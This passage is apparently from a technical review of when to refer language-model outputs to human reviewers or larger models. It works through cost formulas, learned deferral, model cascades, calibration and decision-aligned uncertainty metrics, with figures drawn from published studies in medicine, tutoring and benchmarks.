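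The model categorized 71.5% of 5,000 notes correctly. It kept 72.3% of the notes, getting 84.4% of those right, and referred the other 1,385 for review. The referred notes included 861 of its roughly 1,425 errors. No reviewer took part, but Ali and colleagues assume, as an illustration, that reviewers would correct 70% of the referred errors, or about 603. On that assumption, referral is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a review. But the other 524 referred notes already had the right category. If reviewers changed 30% of those to a wrong one, an error would have to cost at least 3.1 times as much as a review.

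The starting accuracy is also questionable. The same model had an accuracy of 87.9% on the full test set, 16 percentage points higher than on the 5,000 notes supposedly drawn from it at random. Chance can't explain such a large gap in a sample of that size, and Ali and colleagues don't explain it. If the higher figure is right, reviewers have far fewer errors to catch.

Breast cancer screening provides better evidence, because radiologists used the system in actual practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied about 462,000 women in Germany, where two radiologists read every scan. The software labelled a scan "normal" when it rated cancer very unlikely. It showed a warning when it rated cancer very likely but the radiologist saw nothing wrong. The remaining scans got neither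 a label nor a warning.

Radiologists with this support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so this wasn't a randomized trial, and some used it mainly for scans already labelled normal. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically.

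In the study, radiologists read every scan. The large saving in work comes from what Eisemann and colleagues call a "fictitious scenario", in which nobody reads the scans the software labels normal. Reading work would then fall by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still be 16.7% higher than without the software.

In the study's group with software support, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans labelled normal. At the average reading time of 39 seconds and with two readers per scan, each cancer found took about 170 hours of reading and came with 94 recalls of women without cancer. For the other scans, the same calculation gives less than two and a half hours of reading per cancer. Whether to stop reading the scans labelled normal depends on whether finding one more cancer is worth that much reading time and that many false alarms.

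A randomized trial in Sweden, MASAI, tested a less drastic version with 105,934 women. According to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026), the software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and also helped them detect cancers. ecancer reports that this cut reading work by 44%, and that 12% fewer women had a cancer diagnosis in the two years after screening, although the second difference wasn't statistically significant. Because the software did both jobs, we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from sending doubtful scans to a second reader.

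Trials like this are rare. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, found that 18 of its 21 studies used past data and only one was a randomized trial.

### How people react to a referral

Simulations usually combine a model's past answers with decisions that people made without it. This assumes that people decide referred cases as they would if the model didn't exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and chose treatments. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and a model scored each condition separately.

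The main comparison covers conditions for which the model's score was nearly always wrong. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without the model and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong scores. Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of the scores. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then wrongly left conditions untreated more often than they did without the model.

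The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a hidden score did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but they may still have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat may be more harmful here than treating needlessly, so weighting the two errors by their harm could make the referrals look worse than measuring accuracy alone does.

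The clinician's 62% accuracy also affects the cut-off. With h = 0.62 and a review that costs a fifth as much as an error, referral lowers the expected cost only when p is below 0.42. A hospital that assumed the reviewer was never wrong would refer every case with p below 0.8, including many on which the model is more accurate than the clinician.

### Queues and missing feedback

A fixed R also assumes that someone is always free to take the case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a cost for each period a case waits. In its experiments, the costs are 1 for an error, 0.25 for a referral and 0.03 for each period of waiting. The experts are always right and take about three periods per case on average.

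If referred cases never had to wait, those with confidence below 0.75 would go to a person. With waiting, and if no further cases arrive, the cut-off is about 0.69 when the queue is empty, 0.35 when four cases are waiting and 0.09 when seven are. If more cases are expected, the cut-offs are even lower, because each referral also delays the cases behind it. An answer can therefore deserve a review when the queue is short but not when it is long, even if its confidence is the same.

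Tiredness has a similar effect, but it lowers h instead of raising R. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that accounts for how many cases the reviewer has already handled.

Referral also determines what a company can learn about its system. If only referred cases get a human check, nobody finds out which accepted answers were wrong. A few early answers that are correct by chance at one confidence level can lead the system to accept everything at that level, and then it gets no new labels to correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious estimate of accuracy at each level until enough reviews have come in.

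Their experiments also show that trusting an uncalibrated score can lead to much worse decisions. They asked small Qwen models each medical exam question 20 times and used the agreement among the answers as the confidence score. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. On these questions, a policy that treated agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as their best method.

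### Learning to defer

A confidence cut-off uses an estimate of p and treats h as a constant. The main alternative is learning to defer, in which developers train the model and the referral rule together, using records of the expert's decisions. The system can then learn which cases the expert handles well, as well as which ones the model handles poorly. Saketos and colleagues trace the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020).

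Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on two kinds of ticket, hardware faults and access requests, and R/E is 0.2. The person is right 95% of the time on hardware faults and 65% of the time on access requests. Hardware faults should go to the person, because the gain in accuracy, 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, is more than 0.2. Access requests should stay with the model, which is more accurate on them and costs less. A cut-off on confidence can't separate the two kinds, because p is the same for both.

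Learning to defer should work better than a cut-off on the model's confidence when the expert's accuracy varies between cases in a way the system can predict. It can also help when the model is too small to do everything well, because joint training lets the model concentrate on cases the expert won't see. If the expert is about equally accurate on all cases and the model is already fixed, a cut-off on well-calibrated confidence is close to the best possible rule and much simpler.

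The method also needs more data, because developers must have the expert's decisions as well as the right answers. The recorded decisions become less useful when the staff change. Developers usually can't retrain a commercial language model jointly with the referral rule, but later versions of the method learn only the rule and leave the model fixed. These versions still need labelled examples, and *L2D-Clinical* (2026), which applies learned deferral to medical text, lists the lack of them in a new setting as an unsolved problem. Gupta didn't test learning to defer on the tickets, and the data wouldn't have allowed a full test because they contain the correct queue for each ticket but not human sorters' mistakes.

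## Deciding which questions go to a larger model

Questions can go to a larger model instead of a person. In a cascade, a cheap model answers every question first and passes some of them to a more expensive model, which is called escalation. Using the larger model costs money, and like a person, it makes mistakes.

### What a cascade costs

Let f be the small model's fee for a question, F the larger model's fee, r the share of questions that the system escalates and E the cost of an error. The average cost of a question is then

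f + rF + E × (share of final answers that are wrong).

The small model's fee applies to every question, because the system can't decide whether to escalate until it has the small model's score. By then the fee is spent, so it doesn't affect the decision. The choice then follows the same rule as referral to a person, with F in place of the cost of the person's time and the larger model's probability of being correct, p′, in place of the person's. If p is the small model's probability of being correct on the same question, escalating is cheaper when

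(p′ − p)E > F.

A question should go to the larger model when the cost of an error times the expected increase in the chance of a correct answer exceeds the larger model's fee. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that no other rule gives a two-model cascade a lower total cost. If the fee is 1 cent and an error costs 20 cents, the larger model must be more than 5 percentage points more likely to be right. If an error costs $10, the difference only has to exceed 0.1 percentage points.

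The small model's fee does matter when the alternative is to send every question straight to the larger model. The cascade saves (1 − r)F in larger-model fees but pays f. If it also makes d more errors per question, it is cheaper overall only when

E < [(1 − r)F − f]/d.

Suppose each question costs 0.1 cents on the smaller model and 1 cent on the larger one, and the cascade escalates 30% of questions and makes two more errors per hundred than the larger model would. The cascade saves 0.6 cents per question compared with using the larger model alone, so the larger model alone is better if an error costs more than 30 cents.

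### Questions that neither model can answer

The escalation rule depends on the gain, p′ − p, but an uncertainty score from the small model estimates only p. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that p is enough when the questions with the lowest p also have the largest gain. This holds if the larger model is equally reliable on every question, and the best policy is then to escalate whenever p is below p′ − F/E.

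They also describe three situations in which confidence can mislead. The larger model may do well on only some kinds of question. Some questions may have such unreliable labels that both models score no better than chance. Or the questions may have changed since training, so the small model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy.

Suppose a small model gets 60 of 100 questions right. The larger model gets those 60 and 10 more right, and both models get the other 30 wrong. An error costs three times the larger model's fee. The table compares a score that detects every error of the small model with a score that gives the lowest confidence to the 10 errors the larger model would correct and the highest to the 30 it would not. Amounts are in multiples of the larger model's fee.

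| Score | AUROC | Escalated | Errors corrected | Fees | Value of corrections | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects every error | 1.00 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Detects correctable errors | 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | +20 |

Using the perfect error detector loses money because 30 of the escalations it triggers incur the fee but only replace one wrong answer with another. It would save money only if an error cost more than four times the fee.

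Real models can share just as many errors. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested two of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 12 billion parameters, on 250 GSM8K problems. The small model got 37.2% right and the larger one 48.4%, and both failed on 42.8%. A perfect error detector would escalate the 62.8% that the small model got wrong, and the larger model would correct 20.0% of all the problems, less than a third of those escalated. On a preliminary sample from PopQA, both models failed on 72% of the questions. Pishehvar and colleagues conclude that these obscure facts call for a document search, since escalation can't supply knowledge that neither model has.

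Another option is to let the small model abstain, which saves the larger model's fee on questions that would have ended in an abstention anyway. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) compares this with cascades in which only the last model may abstain. Across six benchmarks, early abstention reduced the average cost by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, but raised the abstention rate by 4.1%.

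### Two models or more

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for how much accuracy a score adds over escalating the same number of questions at random. For two models, the gain averaged over all escalation rates is

a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½),

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and the larger model. AUROC₁ measures how well the small model's score separates that model's right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC₂ measures how well the same score separates the larger model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the example above, the formula gives 3 percentage points for the perfect error detector and 4.5 for the score with an AUROC of 0.25. A score that mainly reflects how hard a question is for any model raises both terms, and the second cancels much of the first.

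Bouchard also tested cascades drawn from a pool of eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, on five benchmarks with nine scores that need no extra call to a language model. Bouchard used half the questions to choose the models and cut-offs for each budget, and the other half to test them. Averaged over budgets, the best cascade of up to two models was 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

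To find out why, Bouchard simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real ones. When the simulated scores depended only on whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. When they also depended heavily on how hard the question was for all the models, the third model no longer helped, even though the AUROC was still 0.9. The average gain over random escalation fell from 5.7 points to 2.0 on TriviaQA. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it fell from 3.9 to −1.1, so choosing questions at random would have worked better.

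A developer can also train a score to predict the gain itself. Bouchard fitted two scores to the same numerical representations of prompts and responses. One predicted whether the current model was right, and the other predicted the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one, a target that Jitkrittum and colleagues had used. Training on the difference gave two-model cascades a larger gain on four benchmarks and almost the same gain on the fifth. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the gain was 7.32 points instead of 4.65. But the developer has to run both models on the training questions.

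Even a good score is available only after the small model has answered. An earlier abstract of *Is Escalation Worth It?* reports that a lightweight router, which chose a model before any had answered, beat the best cascade on four of five datasets. It suggests that paying for the small model's answer before escalating limits cascades more than a lack of intermediate models does.

### UCCI and the missing fee

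*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) reports a 31% saving on a real workload. The task was to extract up to six details, such as the camera, lens and aperture, from searches people typed into a photo management system. A 4-billion-parameter model answered first, and a 12-billion-parameter model took the escalated searches. Kotte split 75,000 labelled searches into sets for recalibration, choosing the cut-off and testing.

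The uncertainty score is based on the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each step of the answer. Converting this score to a probability of error with isotonic regression lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.12 to 0.03. Kotte then chose the cheapest cut-off that reached an F1 of 0.91. F1 combines the share of extracted details that are correct with the share of true details that the model finds. The small model alone scored 0.847, and the larger one scored 0.932.

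Kotte compares this with three other methods: a cut-off on token entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens), a learned confidence threshold, and conformal prediction, which sets the cut-off to limit how often a certain kind of mistake occurs. In the cost calculation, one call to the larger model counts as 3.02 calls to the small model, based on measured processing times.

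| Method at F1 = 0.91 | Published cost | Escalated | Cost with both fees | Saving with both fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCCI | 2.08 | 53% | 2.61 | 13% |
| Conformal prediction | 2.18 | 58% | 2.76 | 8% |
| Learned threshold | 2.24 | 61% | 2.85 | 6% |
| Entropy threshold | 2.31 | 65% | 2.96 | 2% |
| Larger model only | 3.02 | 100% | 3.02 | 0% |

The last three columns are calculated from the published costs. For an escalated search, Kotte's formula includes only the larger model's cost, although the small model has to run first to produce the score. Adding the small model's cost reduces UCCI's saving from 31% to about 13% and the entropy threshold's saving to almost zero. UCCI is still the cheapest method in the comparison.

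Kotte concludes that engineering effort should go into calibration rather than tuning cut-offs. But *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that moving the cut-off on the raw score works as well as recalibrating if the true probability never falls as the score rises. Isotonic regression makes the same assumption and keeps the order of the scores. A well-chosen cut-off on the raw token gaps should therefore escalate nearly the same searches as UCCI.

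Kotte doesn't report the cost of that simpler method. The entropy threshold uses a different signal, so its higher cost could come from a worse ranking. Conformal prediction uses the raw token gaps, and the small difference between its cost and UCCI's could come from slightly different cut-offs whose F1 scores both round to 0.91. But recalibration also gives a probability of error, which lets a developer calculate a new cut-off when fees or error costs change, instead of searching for one again.

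The workload also suited a cascade based on confidence. The larger model's F1 was 0.928 on the escalated searches and 0.932 overall, so it was about equally reliable on both, as the simple cut-off requires. But the saving lowered F1 by 0.022 compared with using the larger model alone. If F1 is treated loosely as the share of correct answers, the larger model alone is better once an error costs more than about six calls to it.

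### Scoring students' explanations

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested stated confidence on work from Khan Academy, an online learning organization. Students discussed their solutions to mathematics problems with a chatbot, and a model judged whether they had shown they understood a given idea. Three experts also judged each of the 2,100 cases, and their majority vote counted as correct. Burleigh measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

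Each small model gave a judgment and a confidence from 0 to 100 in one reply. Burleigh looked for the cheapest cut-off that kept kappa within 0.02 of the larger model's.

| Small → larger model | AUROC | Escalated | Cost saving | Kappa, larger model | Kappa, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 7% | 76% | 0.819 | 0.802 |
| GPT-5.4 nano → GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 47% | 49% | 0.770 | 0.763 |
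| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → Pro | 0.678 | 13% | 81% | 0.810 | 0.783 |

These savings include both fees. For Claude and GPT, the loss of agreement was too small to distinguish from chance, although Claude's could have been as large as 0.039. The Gemini cascade had a clear loss, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.042. Flash-Lite gave only three different confidence values, all close to 100, so no cut-off could reach the target, and Burleigh used the cut-off with the highest kappa instead.

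The Gemini cascade thus saved the most but had the worst result. Percentage saved is a poor measure of a cascade because a system that never escalates would save even more.

Comparing only one company's models can also mean missing a cheaper option. Haiku alone had a kappa of 0.783 and cost $1.64 per thousand judgments. The GPT cascade had a kappa of 0.763 and cost about $3.54 per thousand, calculated from Burleigh's prices.

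Many of the low-confidence judgments were also hard for people. Haiku's average confidence was 91% when the three experts agreed and 83% when they didn't. On the judgments Haiku escalated, its kappa was 0.21 and Opus's was 0.47, so the larger model helped but was still far less reliable there than on the full set. When experts disagree, even an excellent model can't match the majority vote every time.

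### Paying for the score

Haiku's confidence adds only a few tokens to its reply, but some scores require many replies. Pishehvar and colleagues studied a version of semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question from the small model, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. With ten samples per GSM8K problem, its AUROC was 0.871 for detecting the small model's errors and 0.734 for detecting problems that only the larger model would get right.

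With n samples, the fees per question are nf + rF. This is less than F, the price of always using the larger model, only when

F/f > n/(1 − r).

With ten samples per problem and an escalation rate of 56%, the cascade breaks even only if a call to the larger model costs about 23 times as much as a call to the small one. Pishehvar and colleagues estimate a ratio of 12 from the models' sizes. At that ratio, the cascade cost as much as 16.7 small-model calls per problem, 39% more than calling the larger model every time.

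Fewer samples gave a better result. The table shows some of the settings they tried, where "combined" means semantic entropy together with token probability.

| Samples | Score | Escalated | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Combined | 70% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
| 5 | Combined | 40% | 50.8% | 9.8 |
| 5 | Semantic entropy | 55% | 52.0% | 11.6 |
| 10 | Semantic entropy | 55% | 51.2% | 16.6 |
| – | Larger model only | 100% | 48.4% | 12.0 |

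With three or five samples, these cascades were cheaper and more accurate than the larger model, because they kept some correct answers that the larger model would have replaced with wrong ones. But the differences are small, since 50.8% of 250 problems is only six more correct answers than 48.4%. Pishehvar and colleagues also tried the cut-offs on the same problems they used for the results.

Token probability needs only one answer from the small model. Applying Bouchard's formula to the published AUROCs gives an average gain over random escalation of about 3.7 points for token probability and 5.2 points for semantic entropy with ten samples. At the same escalation rate, the nine extra small-model calls therefore add about 1.5 points, which is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth nearly 600 such calls. This understates the benefit of sampling because both figures use the small model's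 most common answer as the baseline, and that answer was right 31.2% of the time with three samples and 39.2% with ten.

With the same 11.6 units, a cascade that samples one answer per problem could escalate 88% of problems, compared with 55% for a cascade that samples five. The one-answer cascade would keep so few of the small model's answers that its accuracy would probably be close to the larger model's 48.4%, below the 52.0% for five samples. Pishehvar and colleagues didn't run the one-answer cascade, so this comparison is an estimate.

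Other studies give some support to the scores that take less compute. Pishehvar and colleagues cite work by Soiffer and colleagues in which token-level confidence outperformed agreement between small models on short factual questions. Fanconi and van der Schaar, in *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, report that a score based on token probability gave the best balance across their datasets.

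The price ratio can settle the matter before any experiment. At Burleigh's prices, ten replies from Haiku would cost $16.40 per thousand judgments, more than the $9.49 for Opus. Ten replies from GPT-5.4 nano would cost $3.00, which leaves room to escalate up to 56% of the judgments before the total exceeds the $6.88 for GPT-5.4. (Providers that charge for the prompt only once would make sampling cheaper.)

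Sometimes a simple measure of a question's difficulty can predict errors about as well as an uncertainty score. On synthetic arithmetic problems, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. Pishehvar and colleagues then ranked the problems by the number of digits times the number of operations, which a program can read from the question without calling a model. This ranking scored 0.839 and 0.830. On GSM8K, they measured difficulty by the number of calculation steps in the official solution, which a working system wouldn't have. Even with that advantage, this baseline reached only 0.649, so semantic entropy did add information there.

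They also tried replacing the samples with a search for similar past questions on which both models' results were already known. This takes almost no compute per question and directly uses the larger model's record. It predicted the larger model's success with an AUROC of 0.908 on synthetic arithmetic, but only 0.518 on GSM8K, about the same as guessing. Similar arithmetic problems were also similarly difficult, but in GSM8K similar wording was a poor guide to difficulty.

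### Calibrated on average, wrong within groups

A cut-off treats all answers with the same score alike, even if some are much more reliable than others. Suppose a hundred answers have a confidence of 0.8 and 80 of them are correct, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. But 50 of them are about common drugs and have a 95% chance of being correct, while the other 50 are about rare drugs and have a 65% chance.

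A user with L = 3 has a threshold of 0.75 and accepts all hundred answers, for an expected total of 80 − 20 × 3 = 20 points. Accepting only the answers about common drugs would earn 40 points on average. Each answer about a rare drug loses an average of 0.4 points, which is (1 + L) times the difference between 0.65 and 0.75. This loss has the same form as the regret in RiskEval, with the true probability p in place of the stated confidence.

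Grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among answers with the same score, here 0.15² = 0.0225. The harm it causes depends on the threshold. At L = 1, both groups are above the threshold of 0.5, so the user loses nothing by treating them alike. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on the harm from a given grouping loss. They separate this harm from that due to miscalibration, which recalibration can remove. In experiments on language tasks, they used the bounds to identify cases where further training of the model would help more than recalibration alone.

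*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) notes that recalibration can even make grouping loss worse when it gives different scores the same value. Isotonic regression often does this because its output rises in steps. If the original scores were 0.82 for common drugs and 0.78 for rare ones, merging them at 0.8 would discard the information the user needs.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) uses this idea to decide which questions to escalate. It estimates the excess decision risk of each prediction, which is the expected loss from acting on the model's score instead of the true probability. The true probability is unknown, so the estimate relies on finding subgroups in which the model is systematically overconfident or underconfident. In the drug example, the excess decision risk is 0.4 points for an answer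 about a rare drug and zero for one about a common drug. The cascade would therefore escalate the questions about rare drugs, even though every answer has the same confidence score.

Their experiments used questions with uncertain outcomes, so even a perfect model could not always be right. They found substantial grouping loss, which was smaller in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. Escalating the predictions with the highest excess decision risk gave higher accuracy at a lower cost than competing methods.

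This approach avoids a failure that Jitkrittum and colleagues describe. If an outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss and the small model gives it a probability of 50%, the model's confidence is low but its excess decision risk is zero, so the system doesn't pay to send the question to the larger model. However, the estimate compares the small model with a perfect forecaster, not with the larger model. If both models are overconfident about rare drugs, escalating those questions will still waste the fee. The method also needs labelled answers and enough information about each question to find the subgroups.

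### Putting a price on errors

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) expresses all these costs in dollars. Its price of error is the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake. It also sets a price for each second of waiting and a price for each abstention.

For example, they estimate the price of a diagnostic error from malpractice claims. They take an average payout of $500,000 per lawsuit and calculate that about one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error. This is the cost to the doctor or insurer and leaves out most of the harm to patients, so the cost to society is probably much higher.

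Zellinger and Thomson ran their cascades on the hardest problems in MATH, with Qwen3 235B as the larger model and Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4.1 as the first model. The first model checked its own answer, and the score was the probability it gave that the answer was correct. They set the cut-off on 250 problems and tested it on another 250.

When waiting cost nothing, Qwen3 alone generally beat the cascades once an error cost more than $0.10. Cascades were more attractive when time mattered, because their first model answered much faster. The error cost above which Qwen3 alone did better rose to $10 when waiting cost $0.50 per minute, and to $1,000 at $10 per minute. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model, since errors are likely to cost far more than the model's fees.

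Llama 3.1 405B was an exception. As a single model it did worse than Llama 3.3 70B, but it was better at detecting its own errors. A cascade that started with it beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, even at $10,000 per error. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have made its self-checks look more accurate than they were, although it could see the correct solution when grading. If the result holds, a cascade that makes no more errors than the larger model can remain worthwhile at any price per error.

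Bouchard's gains of 2.1 to 8.2 points are averages over budgets, most of which rule out using the most accurate model for every question. Such a budget makes little sense if an error costs several dollars and the best model costs a few cents, so the gains don't contradict the advice to use the strongest model.

In Burleigh's results with newer models, Opus was right on 92.9% of judgments and Haiku on 91.7%. Burleigh doesn't give the cascade's accuracy, but the cascade's kappa is about halfway between theirs, which suggests an accuracy of roughly 92.3%. Per thousand judgments, the cascade then costs $0.63 more than Haiku and avoids about six errors, or $0.10 per error avoided. Using Opus for everything costs another $7.22 and avoids about six more, or roughly $1.30 each. Haiku alone would be best if a wrong judgment costs less than $0.10, Opus alone if it costs more than $1.30, and the cascade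 in between. These estimates are very uncertain, because six errors per thousand is only about a dozen of the 2,100 judgments.

Speed may matter more than fees here, since a student is waiting for the next question. The cascade's median response time was 2.1 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for Opus. If we assigned a high enough dollar cost to waiting, the cascade would remain the better choice even when each error cost well over $1.30.

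All these limits depend on prices at the time of the study. If both fees fall tenfold and accuracy stays the same, the limit also falls tenfold, so the $0.10 that Zellinger and Thomson found in 2025 would become $0.01. The limit falls faster if only the larger model gets cheaper. In the earlier example with fees of 0.1 and 1 cent, halving both fees lowers the limit from 30 cents to 15, while halving only the larger model's fee lowers it to 12.5. If the larger model's fee drops below about 0.14 cents, the cascade costs more in fees than using the larger model on every question. Cutting the small model's fee raises the limit, but even a free small model would raise it only from 30 cents to 35.

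## Checking uncertainty metrics against real payoffs

If you know what an error costs, you can calculate what an uncertainty score is worth, as Zellinger and Thomson did in dollars. Researchers who don't know those costs report log loss, ECE or AUROC and hope that these metrics rank methods in the same order as users' payoffs would. In June 2026, Schneider and colleagues tested whether they do, first with proofs and then with experiments.

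### Decision-alignment

Suppose the decisions in a family differ in one number, such as the threshold t. An evaluator can weight each value of t by how common users with that threshold are likely to be. Schneider and colleagues call these weights a prior. A metric is decision-aligned with the family if, for some prior, it always ranks two sets of predictions in the same order as their weighted average payoffs, including ties.

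The definition applies only when both sets of predictions are about the same outcomes, so it covers two scoring methods applied to the same answers but not two models that give different answers.

In the penalty game, the total payoff is a sum over separate questions, so the effect of changing one answer's confidence doesn't depend on the other answers. A decision-aligned metric has to produce the same order as this sum, so it must share this property, which ECE lacks.

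Suppose four answers have confidences between 0.7 and 0.8, and three are correct, so the accuracy in this group is 0.75. A new method raises the confidence of one correct answer from 0.72 to 0.78. A user with L = 3 used to withhold this answer and now gives it.

| Confidence of the other three | ECE before | ECE after | Change in the user's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0 | 0.015 | +1 |
| 0.74 | 0.015 | 0 | +1 |

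The user gains a point in both cases, but ECE gets worse in the first and better in the second. Ranking metrics have the same problem. Raising the answer's confidence from 0.72 to 0.78 improves AUROC if a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.75, but leaves it unchanged if no wrong answer has a confidence in that range. Schneider and colleagues prove that no prior can make ECE, AURC or AUROC decision-aligned with payoffs of this kind. The proof rules out perfect agreement, but these metrics could still agree with the payoff most of the time.

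### The user that each metric implies

Schneider and colleagues also study two other kinds of decision. In one, the user picks k items from a long list, as when a film service recommends a few titles, and the payoff is the share of picks that are good. In the other, the user either predicts a quantity, with a penalty equal to the squared error, or abstains, with a penalty of λ. The best policy is then Chow's rule for quantities, which is to abstain when the predicted variance (the expected squared error) exceeds λ.

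| Metric | Yes-or-no decision | Picking k items | Predicting a quantity or abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Mostly users with extreme thresholds | No user | Mostly users who can abstain almost for free |
| Brier score | All thresholds equally | No user | – |
| Accuracy | Only t = 0.5 | Only a user who takes the whole list | – |
| Mean squared error | – | No user | Only a user who never abstains |
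| ECE, AURC, AUROC | No user | No user | No user |

The first column follows from the threshold weights of proper scores. The second follows from the case of a list with no good items. Every selection from that list has a payoff of zero, but the metrics still differ between predictions, so they can't match the payoff.

The log loss result for quantities takes one more step. Suppose a forecast is a bell curve with variance v, and its squared error turns out to be e. Let the weight on users be proportional to 1/λ², starting from a small minimum ε. Users with λ below v abstain and pay λ, while the others use the forecast and lose e. Their total loss is

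∫ᵥ λ⁻² e dλ (from v to infinity) + ∫ λ⁻¹ dλ (from ε to v) = e/v + ln v − ln ε.

Apart from constants, this is the log loss of a bell curve. Half the weight falls on users whose abstention cost is between ε and 2ε. Without a minimum cost, the total would be infinite, so log loss is aligned here only if the evaluator excludes forecasts with very small variances.

### Choosing the costs in advance

Schneider and colleagues propose choosing the prior openly instead. A prior-weighted utility metric is the average payoff over a family of decisions, with plausible weights and the sign reversed so that lower is better. Every such metric is a proper scoring rule.

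To choose the prior, the evaluator first names the decision and finds the range of its cost parameter. If the parameter lies between 0 and 1, the usual choice is a beta distribution, which has a single peak for the settings used here. The evaluator places the peak using one fact about the field and sets the width according to their confidence in that fact. For yes-or-no decisions, Schneider and colleagues assume that missing a case typically costs about ten times as much as a false alarm, which puts the peak at a threshold of 0.1. Their curve, Beta(2, 10), has a median of 0.148, and 90% of its weight lies between 0.033 and 0.364. A missed case costs 5.8 times as much as a false alarm at the median, and 1.7 to 29 times as much across that range.

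They fixed their priors before the experiments and advise against fitting them to data, because an evaluator could then select the prior that favours a particular model, possibly on purpose. They recommend publishing the prior and repeating the comparison with another one.

Users of a language model, by contrast, often lose more from a wrong answer, which corresponds to a false alarm, than they gain from a correct one. Beta(2, 10) places only about 0.6% of its weight on such users. Its mirror image, Beta(10, 2), has a median penalty L of 5.8 and 90% of its weight between 1.7 and 29.

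This choice can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example of a hundred answers, method X gave every answer the same confidence, while method Y gave lower scores to the less reliable half. If giving a wrong answer loses t points and withholding a correct one loses 1 − t, X is ahead by about 0.07 points per hundred answers under Beta(2, 10), but Y is ahead by about 0.43 under Beta(10, 2).

### Ten models on each dataset

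Schneider and colleagues trained ten classifiers, from logistic regression to groups of neural networks, on each of five public datasets, on subjects such as heart disease and bank marketing. They also trained ten regression models on each of five other datasets. They then ranked the ten models by each metric and by payoff, and repeated this on 100 differently sampled test sets.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A tau of 0.8 therefore means the rankings agree on 90% of pairs, not the 80% given in the paper's explanation.

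The table averages the published medians over the five datasets in each task. The last row uses the prior-weighted metric designed for that decision.

| Metric | Yes-or-no decision | Picking k items, classification | Predicting or abstaining, regression | Picking k items, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Brier score | 0.58 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.03 | – | – |
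| Mean squared error | – | – | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| ECE | 0.39 | −0.05 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| AURC | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| AUROC | 0.29 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Prior-weighted | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

For yes-or-no decisions, which are the most similar to choosing whether to answer or abstain, log loss was not far behind the new metric. AURC did better than accuracy, even though AURC is not decision-aligned and accuracy is, but only with users at t = 0.5. The standard metrics did much worse on the other decisions. On a wine-quality dataset, log loss had a tau of −0.48 with the payoff from predicting or abstaining, so it tended to rank the less useful models higher.

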